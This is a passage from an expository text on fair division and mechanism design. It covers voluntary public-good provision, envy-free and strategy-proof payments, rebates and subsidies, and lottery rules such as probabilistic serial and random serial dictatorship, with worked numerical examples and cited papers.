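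Receipts per head are then at most the average of these two amounts, which is 1.5H − L, while the average cost per head is 0.5H + 0.5L. Payments can cover the cost only if H is at least 1.5 times L. By Bayes' rule, H/(H + L) is the average share of people with high values when the project goes ahead, so this share must be at least 60%, but in a large group it is nearly always close to 50%.

| Number of people | How often the project is worth more than it costs | How often they can build it voluntarily |
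|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 62% |
| 100 | almost always | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost always | less than once in a billion |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved the general result in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. Under very mild conditions, if everyone must agree and types are independent, the probability that a group goes ahead when doing so is efficient tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient. The Coase theorem, by contrast, predicts that bargaining will always reach the efficient outcome. Jackson and Kremer derive the failure of voluntary projects as a simple corollary of their theorem.

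Lehrer and Neeman extend the result to people who know a good deal about their neighbours but little about the wider group. In their model, the outcome of anonymous bargaining stops depending on anyone's preferences or information as the group grows, so either nothing changes or some people must accept a loss. The outcome is constant in the limit because the model has no unknown common state. Their most striking real example is American oil fields, which are more efficient when all the owners run them as one unit. People generally agreed on this, but in 1975, more than a century after Americans discovered oil in 1859, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

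The project can go ahead if people don't have the right to refuse. Hellwig shows that with a continuum of people and an unknown state that affects how much they value the project, sharing the cost equally is compatible with truthful reports and an efficient decision. No single report affects the decision or the tax, so nobody gains by lying, but people with low values still lose 0.5 each.

Excluding people who don't pay also works, but it reduces the total gain. If only those who pay 2 can use the project, the half with high values each gain 1, and their payments cover the cost. People with low values stay out and envy nobody, because they would not pay 2 for something they value at 0.5. Letting them use the project would cost nothing extra, so excluding them lowers the total gain from 0.75 to 0.5 per head.

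The problem also disappears if the cost does not rise with the number of people. If the project costs 100 in total, 250 people can pay 0.4 each, and even those with low values gain. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, shows that when costs and individual benefits do not depend on the number of participants, voluntary provision approaches the efficient level as the group grows, provided the efficient level is bounded.

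## What envy-freeness demands when money can change hands

Money can prevent the envy that an indivisible prize causes, because a planner can charge whoever gets the prize or pay those who go without. In this section, a person's *value* for an item, v, is the most they would pay for it. Someone who gets the item and pays p has utility v − p, so an extra euro is worth the same to them at any level of wealth. A person's bundle includes any payment they make or receive, and "envy-free" means ex post envy-free except in one example with a lottery.

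### One price for all the winners

A planner has m identical flats for n households, each of which wants one, and there are fewer flats than households. If no household envies another, four things follow:

1. All winners pay the same price, p, since a winner who paid more would envy one who paid less.
2. All losers receive the same sum, t, which may be zero, for the same reason.
3. A winner with value v does not envy the losers, so v − p ≥ t, which means that v ≥ p + t.
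4. A loser with value v does not envy the winners, so t ≥ v − p, which means that v ≤ p + t.

The flats therefore go to the m households with the highest values, even though efficiency was not a requirement. The difference in money between winners and losers, p + t, lies between the m-th and (m+1)-th highest values.

Suppose there are four flats and nine households, which value a flat at €100, €200 and so on up to €900. For the allocation to be envy-free, the four households with values from €600 to €900 must get the flats, and the price each winner pays plus the compensation each loser receives must total between €500 and €600. The planner could charge winners €550 and pay losers nothing, or charge winners €300 and pay each loser €250.

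This band narrows as the group grows. If the values of n households are drawn at random between 0 and 1, they cut that range into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The band is one of these pieces, so its average width is 0.1 for nine households and 0.001 for 999, however many flats there are.

With other distributions, it matters whether the number of goods per household stays fixed as the group grows. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit. The average width of the band is then 1/m, where m is the number of flats. If there is one flat for every two households, the average width is 0.002 for 1,000 households and keeps shrinking as more apply. If there is only one flat, the highest value exceeds the second-highest by 1 on average, no matter how many households apply.

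Even in a small group, a planner cannot charge poorer households less without causing envy. If the household with a value of 0.6 is poor and pays 0.3 while the other three winners pay 0.55, those three envy it. If the planner instead offers a flat for 0.25 to a poor household with a value of 0.3, households with higher values that miss out will envy it. An allowance for poor losers alone would make the other losers envy them. The planner can only choose p + t within the band and give everyone the same extra sum.

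This is a serious limitation because the value a household places on a flat depends partly on its wealth. A poor family may need a flat more than anyone and still be unable to pay much for it, and the test then requires the flat to go to somebody richer. The planner could set a separate price for low-income households and ignore envy between income groups, but richer tenants would still prefer the cheaper flats.

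### Swapping places and making false reports

Requiring honest reporting also limits prices. If a strategy-proof mechanism gives the flats to the households with the highest values, never forces anyone to take part and never pays anyone, each winner must pay the (m+1)-th highest value, which is 0.5 in the example. If winners paid more, one of them could report a value just above 0.5, still get a flat and pay less.

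Devanur, Hartline and Yan (2018), in *Envy Freedom and Prior-free Mechanism Design*, compare the two constraints for people who differ only in how much they value one service. List the n people from the highest value, v_1, to the lowest, v_n, and let x_i be the probability that person i gets the service. Payments that prevent envy exist exactly when nobody has a better chance than someone with a higher value. The largest such payments that people would still accept are

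p_i = v_i(x_i − x_(i+1)) + v_(i+1)(x_(i+1) − x_(i+2)) + … + v_n x_n.

Strategy-proof payments depend on what person i would have got by reporting some other value z while everyone else's report stayed the same:

p_i = v_i x_i(v_i) − ∫ x_i(z) dz, with z running from 0 to v_i.

When m identical items go to the people with the m highest values, the first formula gives the m-th highest value and the second gives the (m+1)-th. These are the top and bottom of the band, so the two results get closer as the band narrows.

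The two formulas differ because a person who swaps places with someone leaves the rest of the group unchanged, while a person who makes a false report joins a group without replacing anyone in it. For example, a seller has two tickets for three people, who value a ticket at 6, 4 and 4. Selling both tickets at 4 brings in 8, but the seller can get 9 by charging the first person 5 for a guaranteed ticket and drawing lots between the other two for the right to buy the second ticket at 4. Before the draw, the first person gains 1 from the guaranteed ticket and would also gain 1 on average in either of the other two places, so nobody is envious. After the draw, the first person envies whoever paid only 4.

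But if the first person claimed a value of 4, three people would draw lots for two tickets. The chance of getting one would be 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the average gain would be 1.33. To make honesty worthwhile, the seller can charge at most 4.67 for the certain ticket. This difference disappears if there are many copies of the three people and the two tickets:

| Copies | Chance of a ticket after falsely claiming 4 | Highest price without envy before the draw | Highest strategy-proof price |
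|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 5 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 5 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 5 | 4.995 |

Devanur and colleagues note that Jackson and Kremer's theorem already implied that the two constraints agree in the limit of large groups. They add that the payments are similar even in small groups under rules like this one, where people's chances change only at values that someone actually has. Under such rules, the strategy-proof payments raise at least half as much as the largest envy-free payments and, for identical items, never more.

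A mechanism can meet either condition without the other. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2010), in *On the Interplay between Incentive Compatibility and Envy Freeness*, list three ways to charge for a single item that goes to the person with the highest value. If the values are 10, 7 and 4, they work as follows:

| Person with 10 | Person with 7 | Person with 4 | Strategy-proof | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
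| pays 7 | pays 0 | pays 0 | yes | yes |
| pays 0 | receives 7 | receives 7 | no | yes |
| pays 4 | receives 6 | receives 3 | yes | no |

In the second row, the person with 7 could report 9 and receive 9. In the third row, the person with 4 envies the one with 7.

Some allocation rules can be combined with envy-free payments or with strategy-proof payments, but not with payments that are both. Suppose two people share a cake worth 1 or 1.1 to the first and 2 or 2.1 to the second. If both report their lower value, each gets 40% and the rest goes to a third person who values it less. Otherwise, each gets 50%. Because the first two always have equal shares, they must always pay the same amount to avoid envy. When one of them raises their report and their share goes from 40% to 50%, strategy-proofness requires an extra payment of about 0.1 from the first person or about 0.2 from the second. If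 the other then raises their report too, the shares do not change, so the payments cannot either. Each payment would therefore have to rise by about 0.1 if the first person changed their report first and by about 0.2 if the second did, which is impossible because payments depend only on the final reports, not on the order in which they changed.

### People who can use different numbers of items

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which left Bo envious of Ada in the earlier ticket example, prevents envy when each person can use only one item, even if the items differ, as jobs and rooms do but the flats did not. Leonard (1983) first proved this in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*. The payments set one price per item, and everyone gets their favourite item at those prices, so nobody would rather have someone else's item at its price.

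*Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to people who can each use up to a limited number of items and whose values for those items add up. The mechanism is envy-free if everyone has the same limit. More generally, nobody envies a person whose limit is no higher than their own.

Suppose Eva can use at least as many items as Finn. Substituting the payments into the envy test shows that she does not envy him if

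W(without Finn) ≥ W(without Eva) + (Eva's value for Finn's items − Finn's value for them),

where W is the largest total value the remaining people can reach. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues start with the best allocation without Eva, put her in Finn's place and pass some items along between people. The new allocation leaves Finn out and is worth at least as much as the right-hand side. It is possible only because Eva can use as many items as Finn did.

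The argument does not work in the other direction. Bo could envy Ada because she could use both tickets and Bo only one. Other payment rules do not solve the problem if the mechanism must be efficient and strategy-proof and never pay anyone. To see why, suppose there are two items, a and b, and Una can use one while Dov can use both.

With such a mechanism, Una's payment must be a number that depends only on Dov's report, minus the value Dov gets. Dov's payment has the same form with the roles reversed. Let Una's number be F₀ when Dov reports no interest in either item and F₁ when he reports values of 101 and 100. Let Dov's number be G when Una reports 103 and 101. Now consider three cases:

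| Case | Una's values for a and b | Dov's values for a and b | Best allocation | Una pays | Dov pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103, 101 | 0, 0 | a to Una, b to Dov | F₀ | G − 103 |
| 2 | 103, 101 | 101, 100 | a to Una, b to Dov | F₁ − 100 | G − 103 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 101, 100 | both to Dov | F₁ − 201 | not needed |

- In case 1 the items are worthless to Dov, so he is envious unless he pays no more than Una. Therefore G ≤ F₀ + 103.
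- In case 2 Una likes a better than b by 2, so she can pay at most 2 more than Dov. Therefore F₁ ≤ G − 1, which is at most F₀ + 102.
- In case 3 Una gets no items, and the mechanism may not pay her. Therefore F₁ ≥ 201.

Together these imply that F₀ is at least 99. But F₀ is what Una pays when Dov wants nothing, and it cannot depend on the size of the values in this example. If we repeat the argument with 1,000 in place of 100, F₀ must be at least 999. Larger values raise this bound without limit, so no finite F₀ is large enough.

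With two people, the mechanism can avoid the problem if it can pay them. Cohen and colleagues set Una's number to Dov's highest value for a single item, and Dov's number to Una's highest value. Una then pays nothing in case 1, pays 1 in case 2 and receives 100 in case 3, and nobody is ever envious. The 100 has to come from outside because Dov pays nothing.

In *Mechanisms and impossibilities for truthful, envy-free allocations*, Feldman and Lai proved that, even when participants can be paid, no mechanism is efficient, strategy-proof and envy-free for every list of values if there are at least three people, at least three items and unequal capacities. They proved this by treating the search for payments as a linear programme. There are exceptions if there are only two items, or if each item is worth 0 or 1 to each person and the mechanism breaks ties in favour of people who can use more items.

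These results rule out even slight envy for every possible list of values, so we can infer little from them about how much envy a typical large group would have. For example, Bo no longer envied Ada when there were twice as many people and tickets.

### Who gets the money?

When a group shares something it already owns, the payments can waste much of the benefit. Suppose three siblings inherit a piano they value at 10, 7 and 4. The strategy-proof payment is 7, and if that money leaves the family, the siblings together gain only 3.

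They could divide the 7 equally. Everyone gets the same extra sum, so this causes no envy. Each sibling also ends up with at least a third of what the piano is worth to them. But the reports now affect the rebate. The sibling who values the piano at 7 could report 9.9, which would raise the price to 9.9 and everyone's rebate from 2.33 to 3.30.

With m items and a price equal to the (m+1)-th highest value, each person's rebate is m/n times the price. Any loser can raise the price by overstating their value, but only until it reaches the m-th highest value, because a higher report would win them an item at a price above its worth to them. The most they can gain is therefore

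(m/n) × (m-th highest value − (m+1)-th highest value).

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this averages m/(n(n + 1)). With one item, it is about 0.011 for nine people and about one millionth for 999. With 499 items for 999 people, it is 0.0005. If the number of items stays near half the number of people as the group grows, m/n stays close to a half, and the temptation shrinks only because the band narrows.

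No mechanism completely removes the temptation to misreport without causing envy or losing money. Ohseto (2006), in *Characterizations of strategy-proof and fair mechanisms for allocating indivisible goods*, identified all the strategy-proof, envy-free mechanisms for identical items that no other such mechanism improves on. In these mechanisms, the planner sets a tentative price in advance, charges it to the winners and divides the revenue equally. If the price turns out to be below the band, each winner also pays the difference, and if it is above the band, each loser pays back the difference. The group loses these extra payments.

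In the example with nine households and four flats, a tentative price of 0.55 causes no loss. A price of 0.45 causes a total loss of 0.2, because four winners pay another 0.05 each, and a price of 0.7 causes a loss of 0.5. The four flats are worth 3 in total to their tenants.

A planner who knows how values are distributed can guess the price more accurately in a large group. If n households have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are half as many flats as households, and the tentative price is 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.2√n. That is about 5% of the flats' total value for 100 households and 0.5% for 10,000.

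Cavallo (2012), in *Fairness and Welfare Through Redistribution When Utility is Transferable*, explains that no mechanism can always keep the full value within the group while also avoiding envy and giving each of the n people at least 1/n of what they would get if they could choose the allocation alone. When people join voluntarily and there is no outside money, an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism for n different items can lose all the value in the worst case.

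Cavallo instead looked for a mechanism that does well on average, and settled on one that Bailey proposed in 1997 and Cavallo generalised in 2006. For a single item, the winner pays the second-highest value, and each person then gets back 1/n of the second-highest value among the other people. Nobody can affect their own rebate, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. In the piano example, the siblings with 10 and 7 each get back 4/3 and the one with 4 gets back 7/3, so the sibling with 7 envies the one with 4. The family still loses 2. If 27 more relatives joined who valued the piano at less than 4, the loss would fall from 2 to 0.2 and the envy from 1 to 0.1.

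Cavallo simulated this with random values. The table gives the share of the item's value that the group keeps, with and without rebates. "Envy" is how far, on average, people fall short of the outcome they like best in the group, and "shortfall" is how far they fall short of their fair share.

| People | Value kept without rebates | Value kept with rebates | Envy with rebates | Shortfall with rebates |
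|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 77% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 20% | 92% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 7% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A larger group does not always keep a larger share of the value. When the items differ and there is one fewer item than there are people, the group keeps 53% of the value with three people but only 32% with 15. Each person's rebate depends on what the others would pay if that person wanted nothing. The others would then have an item each and hardly compete, so there is little to give back. With two fewer items than people, the share kept rises from 78% to 93% as the group grows.

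Private information causes this budget problem. If everyone's values are known, the siblings can give the piano to the one who values it at 10, who pays each of the others 3.33. All three have a utility of 3.33, nobody is envious and no money leaves the family. *Achieving Envy-freeness and Equitability with Monetary Transfers* (Aziz, 2021) shows that the same method works for any number of items if a set of items is always worth at least as much as the sum of its parts. Each person pays their value for the items they receive, minus an equal share of the total value.

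### Money from outside

If the planner cannot charge anyone, someone outside the group has to pay to remove envy. For a single item, the winner pays nothing and each of the n − 1 losers must receive at least the second-highest value. If everyone values the item at 1, this costs n − 1.

Suppose nobody values any item at more than 1, and each person values a set of items at the sum of their separate values. Then a total subsidy of n − 1 is always enough to make some allocation among n people envy-free, however many items there are. *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (Dupré la Tour and Suzuki, 2026) credits this result to Brustle and colleagues (2020). *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves that the same limit holds when people dislike some of the items.

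The typical cost can be much lower than this limit, but it depends strangely on the number of items. Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, calculated the smallest subsidy for random values between 0 and 1 in very large groups:

| Items per person | Subsidy per person |
|---|---|
| one item for the whole group | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| exactly 1 | nearly 0 (the total grows like log n) |
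| 1.5 | about 0.5 |
| exactly 2 | 0 |
| 2, plus one extra item | nearly 1 |

In the last row, one extra item raises the subsidy from nothing to almost n, which seems odd. The model requires the planner to hand out every item, so someone must get at least three. In a large group, many people value all three at nearly 1 each, while their own two are worth at most 2 in total, so they need almost 1 in money. Others then envy that money, and nearly everyone ends up being paid. Throwing the extra item away would avoid the subsidy.

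The limit of n − 1 is not known to hold when the value of an item depends on what else a person has. If more items are never worse and each one adds at most 1 to a bundle's value, the previous best known limit for groups of every size was about n²/2. Dupré la Tour and Suzuki proved a limit of 5√2 × (n − 1)^(3/2) × √log(4n), which is lower only for groups of more than about 1,800 people because of its large constant. Their proof shows that a suitable allocation exists but does not give a fast way to find it.

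## Lotteries: no envy before the draw, envy after it

Many groups share out indivisible goods without money. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, give dormitory places, committee seats and household chores as examples, and remark that few university faculties would let wealthy members buy their way out of committee work. Without payments, a planner cannot compensate the losers, and a large group almost always has some. But the planner can still hold a lottery in which nobody would trade their chances for another person's.

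### When everyone can have a first choice

Suppose n people share n objects, one each, and nobody is indifferent between any two objects. Every object goes to someone, so anyone who doesn't get their favourite envies the person who does. The assignment is therefore ex post envy-free only if everyone gets their first choice, which requires everyone to have a different favourite.

If each of n people is equally likely to favour any of n objects, independently of the others, there are n^n equally likely lists of favourites. Of these, n! contain no repeats, so the chance that an envy-free assignment exists is n!/n^n.

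| People and objects | Chance that all favourites differ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 20 | about 2 in 100 million |

When all the objects are equally popular, each extra person in a large group divides the chance that everyone has a different favourite by about e ≈ 2.72. If object j is instead each person's favourite with probability p_j, the chance is n! × p_1 × … × p_n, which is largest when all the objects are equally popular.

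The planner can still limit the number of envious people, a goal that *Fair Societies* (2025) studies along with the total and maximum amounts of envy. Each object is somebody's favourite with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% in a large group. At best, the planner gives each of these objects to someone who ranks it first, which leaves about 37% of people envious, a share that does not shrink as the group grows.

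The share of people who envy someone after the draw would shrink if the group and the number of copies of each object grew together. Suppose there are two kinds of room, with enough of each for half the group, and each person is equally likely to prefer either kind. On average, about 4 people out of 100 miss their preferred kind, compared with about 40 out of 10,000. But if 60% of people prefer the same kind, about a tenth of the group misses it, however large the group is.

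### Leaving objects unused

Spare objects can make an envy-free allocation possible. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) gives the example of two people and three houses. One person ranks the houses 1, 2, 3 and the other ranks them 1, 3, 2. If house 1 stays empty, the first can have house 2 and the second house 3 without envy. The paper's algorithm generalises this step by discarding a group's favourites whenever the group has fewer favourites among the remaining houses than members. It repeats this until everyone can have a favourite among the houses left or too few houses remain.

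Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020), in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division*, found that when people rank houses randomly and independently, an envy-free assignment becomes likely once there are more than about e houses per person. A rough argument suggests why. Each occupied house must be one that exactly one person prefers to the house they would otherwise have. If everyone sets the same standard for a good enough house, at most about one house in e meets this condition, so n people need about en houses.

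A hundred people would therefore need about 272 houses, and about 172 would stay empty, including some that several people want. *Asymptotic Existence of Class Envy-free Matchings* (2025) also notes that such assignments may be wasteful. If everyone ranks the houses in the same order, no number of spare houses helps, because everyone else envies the person with the best occupied house.

### Buying chances with equal budgets

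Hylland and Zeckhauser's solution is a market in probabilities. People report how much they value each position, on a scale that reflects their attitudes to gambles. Each person gets the same budget of artificial money, and each position has a price. If a position costs 2, a 40% chance of getting it costs 0.8. A computer buys each person their favourite lottery within the budget, with probabilities that add up to 1. There is always a set of prices at which the expected number of people in each position equals the number of places.

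Like an equal-income market allocation, the result is efficient, and it is envy-free before the draw because everyone chooses from the same menu of lotteries.

In one example, 21 people compete for three positions, A, B and C, each with seven places. Everyone has a budget of 1, and the prices are 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and 0 for C.

| People | Lottery each buys |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70% chance of A, 30% chance of C |
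| 8 | 87.5% chance of B, 12.5% chance of C |
| 3 | C for certain |

One of the eight who buy chances of B likes A best. She values A at 100, B at 86 and C at 0, so the lottery over B and C is worth 75 to her and the one over A and C is worth only 70.

After the draw, three of the ten people who hoped for A get C instead and are envious. One of the eight who hoped for B also gets C, and the woman who likes A best is envious in any case, so four or five of the 21 envy someone. No assignment could leave fewer than four people envious, because 11 people rank A first.

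The planner can't draw each person's position separately, because too many people might win the same one. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe a joint draw that fills every position exactly and gives each person the probabilities they bought.

The market allocation also reflects how strongly people prefer each position. Suppose three people compete for one place each in A, B and C. Two of them value the positions at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each position, and their expected utilities are 36.7, 36.7 and 60. If the third person takes B and the others toss a coin for A and C, the expected utilities rise to 50, 50 and 80. The market produces this result when each person has a budget of 1 and the prices of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

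However, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their values. In another three-person example, someone who values the positions at 100, 60 and 0 raises her expected utility from 53.3 to 55.0 by claiming to value the second at about 77. In a similar example with 81 people and 27 places in each position, any misreport would lower her expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore expect people to report honestly when there are many people for each position.

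### Eating chances at equal speed

People may find it hard to say that one school is worth exactly 60% of another. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) proposes the *probabilistic serial* rule, which needs only rankings. Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe it as a process in which all agents start eating their favourite object at the same speed. An object runs out when agents have spent a total of one unit of time eating it, and those eating it then move on to their favourite among the objects that remain. The time an agent spends eating an object is that agent's chance of getting it.

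For example, three flatmates have to divide rooms A, B and C among themselves. From best to worst, Nia ranks them A, B, C; Omar ranks them A, C, B; and Pia ranks them B, A, C.

1. Nia and Omar eat A while Pia eats B. A runs out at time 1/2.
2. Nia moves on to B, which Pia is still eating, and Omar moves on to C. Half of B was left, so it runs out at time 3/4.
3. Nia and Pia join Omar in eating C until time 1.

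| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Omar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pia | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

At every moment, each person is eating their favorite of the objects still available, so nobody prefers what someone else is eating at that moment, and therefore nobody prefers another person's total. This holds for any utilities that agree with the rankings, so it is a stronger result than ex ante envy-freeness for one particular set of utilities.

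Drawing lots for who chooses first, second and third can leave one person envying another before the draw. Under this rule, which economists call *random serial dictatorship*, Nia's chances of getting rooms A, B and C are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, while Pia has a 5/6 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. If Nia values the rooms at 10, 9 and 0, her own lottery is worth 6.5 to her and Pia's is worth 7.5, so she envies Pia.

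Choosing in random order can also leave people with chances they would all gain by trading. Suppose two people rank four rooms A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, D, C. If they choose in random order, each person has a 1/12 chance of their second choice and a 1/12 chance of their last. The first pair could trade their chances of B and D for the second pair's chances of A and C, and all four would be better off. The probabilistic serial rule gives each person a 1/2 chance of their first choice and a 1/2 chance of their third, so no such trade remains. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call such a result *ordinally efficient*, meaning that no other set of chances is better for people whatever their exact utilities. The rule assumes strict rankings, but *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) extends it to people who are indifferent between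 some objects.

### How far the result extends

Fair lotteries also exist when people can receive several goods or care about combinations of them. Cole and Tao allow any utilities, including cases in which two goods are useful only together. Their main assumption is that a feasible allocation remains feasible when people exchange bundles. An efficient, ex ante envy-free lottery then always exists.

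One of their examples shows why ordinary prices are not enough. One person wants goods A and B together, another wants B and C, a third wants A and C, and a fourth wants as many goods as possible. With equal budgets, at the only prices where demand matches supply, each of the first three buys a 3/8 chance of their pair. No lottery can deliver this, because any two of the pairs share a good, so at most one person can get their pair, and the three chances add up to 9/8. Giving each of the first three a 1/3 chance of their pair, and the fourth person the remaining good, is efficient and leaves no envy before the draw.

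But finding such a lottery may be impractical. Cole and Tao show that even two people dividing m goods may have to exchange an amount of information that grows like 2^(m/2), which is about a billion bits for 60 goods.

In *Existence and Optimality of Envy-Free random allocations*, Vakarova (2026) extends the result to infinitely many possible allocations, including divisions of land and schedules of airport slots. She assumes that the set of possible allocations is compact, which ensures that best choices exist, and that it stays the same when any two people swap bundles. People's utilities must be continuous and concave over lotteries, which covers expected utility and some kinds of caution. She proves only the slightly weaker conclusion that no other lottery would make everyone better off.

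In the proof, Vakarova gives each person a weight and considers lotteries that maximise the weighted sum of utilities. Whatever the weights, at least one person with a positive weight envies nobody, for much the same reason that at least one person envies nobody in any efficient allocation of a fixed stock. The proof then uses Sperner's lemma, a result from combinatorics, to show that for some set of weights nobody envies anyone.

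Both results rely on swaps being possible, so neither applies to workers of unequal skill. If the bakers Ines and Jon exchanged jobs, for example, they would produce less bread.

### What honest reporting costs

Pia can gain by lying under the probabilistic serial rule. Suppose she values room B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0. If she claims to rank them A, B, C, everyone starts with A, and her chances become 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. The lie has an expected value of 8 to her, compared with 7.5 for the truth, because it reduces her risk of getting C from 1/4 to 1/6.

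Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, proved that with three or more people, as in the flatmates example, no strategy-proof rule can be both ex post efficient and ex ante envy-free for all utilities that fit the rankings.

When all three tell the truth, efficiency rules out giving Pia room A, because she and whoever had B would want to swap. It also rules out giving Omar B, because Pia would then have C and they would want to swap. Nia and Omar both rank A first, so they must have equal chances of it, 1/2 each. Omar therefore has a 1/2 chance of C. Nia and Pia both rank C last, so they must split the remaining 1/2 chance of it equally, 1/4 each.

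If Pia reports A, B, C, all three must have a 1/3 chance of A. Omar still cannot get B, so he has a 2/3 chance of C. Nia and Pia split the other third equally, so Pia's chance of C is now 1/6. Any efficient, envy-free rule therefore lets her reduce her risk of the worst room by lying about the other two. Nesterov extends the proof to larger groups by adding people who each have a different favourite that nobody else puts first.

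Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, asked how much efficiency a planner must give up to keep a rule strategy-proof and envy-free. They considered cases in which everyone ranks a different object first, so all of them could get their favourite. Suppose a rule is strategy-proof, is ex ante envy-free for all utilities that fit the rankings, and never leaves someone without an object while an acceptable one is left over. In these cases, it can guarantee each person their favourite with probability at most 2/n, where n is the number of people.

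With three people, the limit is 2/3. Suppose Nia ranks the rooms A, B, C while Omar and Pia both rank them B, C, A. Omar and Pia each get B with probability b, C with probability c, and A, their worst room, with probability e. We can assume that the rule doesn't favour some rooms over others, because the planner can relabel the rooms at random before applying it.

1. Suppose Omar and Pia move A up to second place. Strategy-proofness keeps their chance of B at b. Everyone now ranks C last, so each has a 1/3 chance of it, and Omar and Pia each have a 2/3 − b chance of A.
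2. Suppose instead that Nia moves A down to second place. Her chance of C cannot change, so the others' chance of C stays at c. Everyone now ranks B first, so each has a 1/3 chance of it, and Omar and Pia each have a 2/3 − c chance of A.
3. Now suppose that Omar and Pia rank the rooms A, B, C and Nia ranks them B, C, A. Renaming the rooms in steps 1 and 2 and reordering two rooms in each case shows that Omar and Pia must each have a 2/3 − b chance of B and a 2/3 − c chance of C. Their remaining chance of A is b + c − 1/3, which equals 2/3 − e.
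4. Omar's and Pia's chances of A cannot add up to more than 1, so e is at least 1/6. In the original case, Nia's chance of A is 1 − 2e, which is at most 2/3.

If Pia now swaps B and C in her ranking, the three have different favourites. Pia and Omar still rank A last, so nobody's chance of getting A changes, and Nia still gets A, her favourite, at most two-thirds of the time.

Basteck and Ehlers also describe a rule that reaches the limit. The planner draws one person at random, gives that person their favourite, and hands out the rest by lot. Someone whose favourite nobody else ranks first gets it with probability 1/n + (n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1) = 2/n. With 100 people, that is 2%, compared with 1% if the planner ignores their rankings. If all 100 have different favourites, letting them choose in random order would give everyone their favourite for certain.

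The 100 people will almost never all have different favourites, but the same limit applies whenever one person's favourite is the object that everyone else ranks last. The rule that reaches the limit also does badly in ordinary cases. If 100 people have random favourites, it gives about two of them their favourite on average, while choosing in random order does so for about 50. Everyone would prefer the lottery from choosing in random order, even though it may leave some people envious. Basteck and Ehlers call this rather unsatisfactory.

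Relaxing the ban on waste helps a little in small groups. With three people, the best guarantee when everyone has a different favourite rises from 2/3 to at least 5/6, and to 17/18 if the rule must also give the same guarantee to someone whose favourite the others rank last. The best guarantee never rises as n grows, but it is unknown whether it falls as fast as 2/n. If people can refuse some objects, no rule is strategy-proof, envy-free and free of even this mild kind of waste.

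The conflict weakens in large groups if there are many copies of each object. Nesterov reports that the probabilistic serial rule then becomes approximately strategy-proof, while random choosing becomes approximately ordinally efficient. Suppose there are k copies of each flatmate and each room, and one Pia lies in the way described above. With one copy, lying raises her expected utility from 7.5 to 8. With two copies, lying raises it only to 7.6, and with three, lying lowers it to 7.43.

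By contrast, when each newcomer brings a new kind of object, the 2/n limit becomes more severe. This is consistent with Jackson and Kremer's theorem that private information pushes rules towards no envy in large groups, because their model has a fixed number of types.

### Are fair chances enough?

Supporters of lotteries can point out that there is often no better option. Basteck and Ehlers observe that when all objects are acceptable and people's favourites overlap, the only envy-free outcome is to give nobody anything. Compared with a lottery, that would make the winners worse off without helping the losers. A lottery at least gives people equal access to what they want, and the planner can publish the chances before the draw.

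Fair chances also remove one kind of complaint. Nesterov points out that if one person's lottery is worse than another's for any utilities that fit the ranking, the first person can prove it from the reported rankings and published chances alone. Someone who lost a fair draw has no such evidence of unfair treatment.

Luck also evens out when people take part repeatedly. Cole and Tao give the example of volunteers who deliver food from shops to food banks. Most volunteer many times, so their experience over a year is likely to be close to what they could expect in advance.

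This defence does not work for a school place or a kidney, which people may need only once. A loser has to live with the result, and fair odds do not make it any better. Lotteries don't reduce the number of losers either. With random tastes and a different object for each person, at least 37% of people are still envious after the draw. Every assignment here would pass a common weaker test, which ignores one good in the other person's bundle, because nobody has more than one good.

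Avoiding envy before the draw can even increase envy afterwards. In the flatmates' case, every rule discussed here leads to one of three assignments. In two of them, Pia gets B, either Nia or Omar gets A, and only the one who doesn't get A is envious. In the third, Nia gets B, Omar gets A and Pia gets C, so Nia and Pia are both envious. The rules differ in how often they produce the third assignment.

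| Rule | Chance of the third assignment | Average number of envious people | Can Nia envy Pia before the draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices take priority | 0 | 1 | yes |
| People choose in random order | 1/6 | 1.17 | yes |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/4 | 1.25 | no |

Harvard gave priority to first choices when it assigned students to residential houses in 1977. According to Hylland and Zeckhauser, administrators believed that many students misreported their preferences. A student whose favourite house was very popular could list a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance of the favourite for a much better chance of the second choice.

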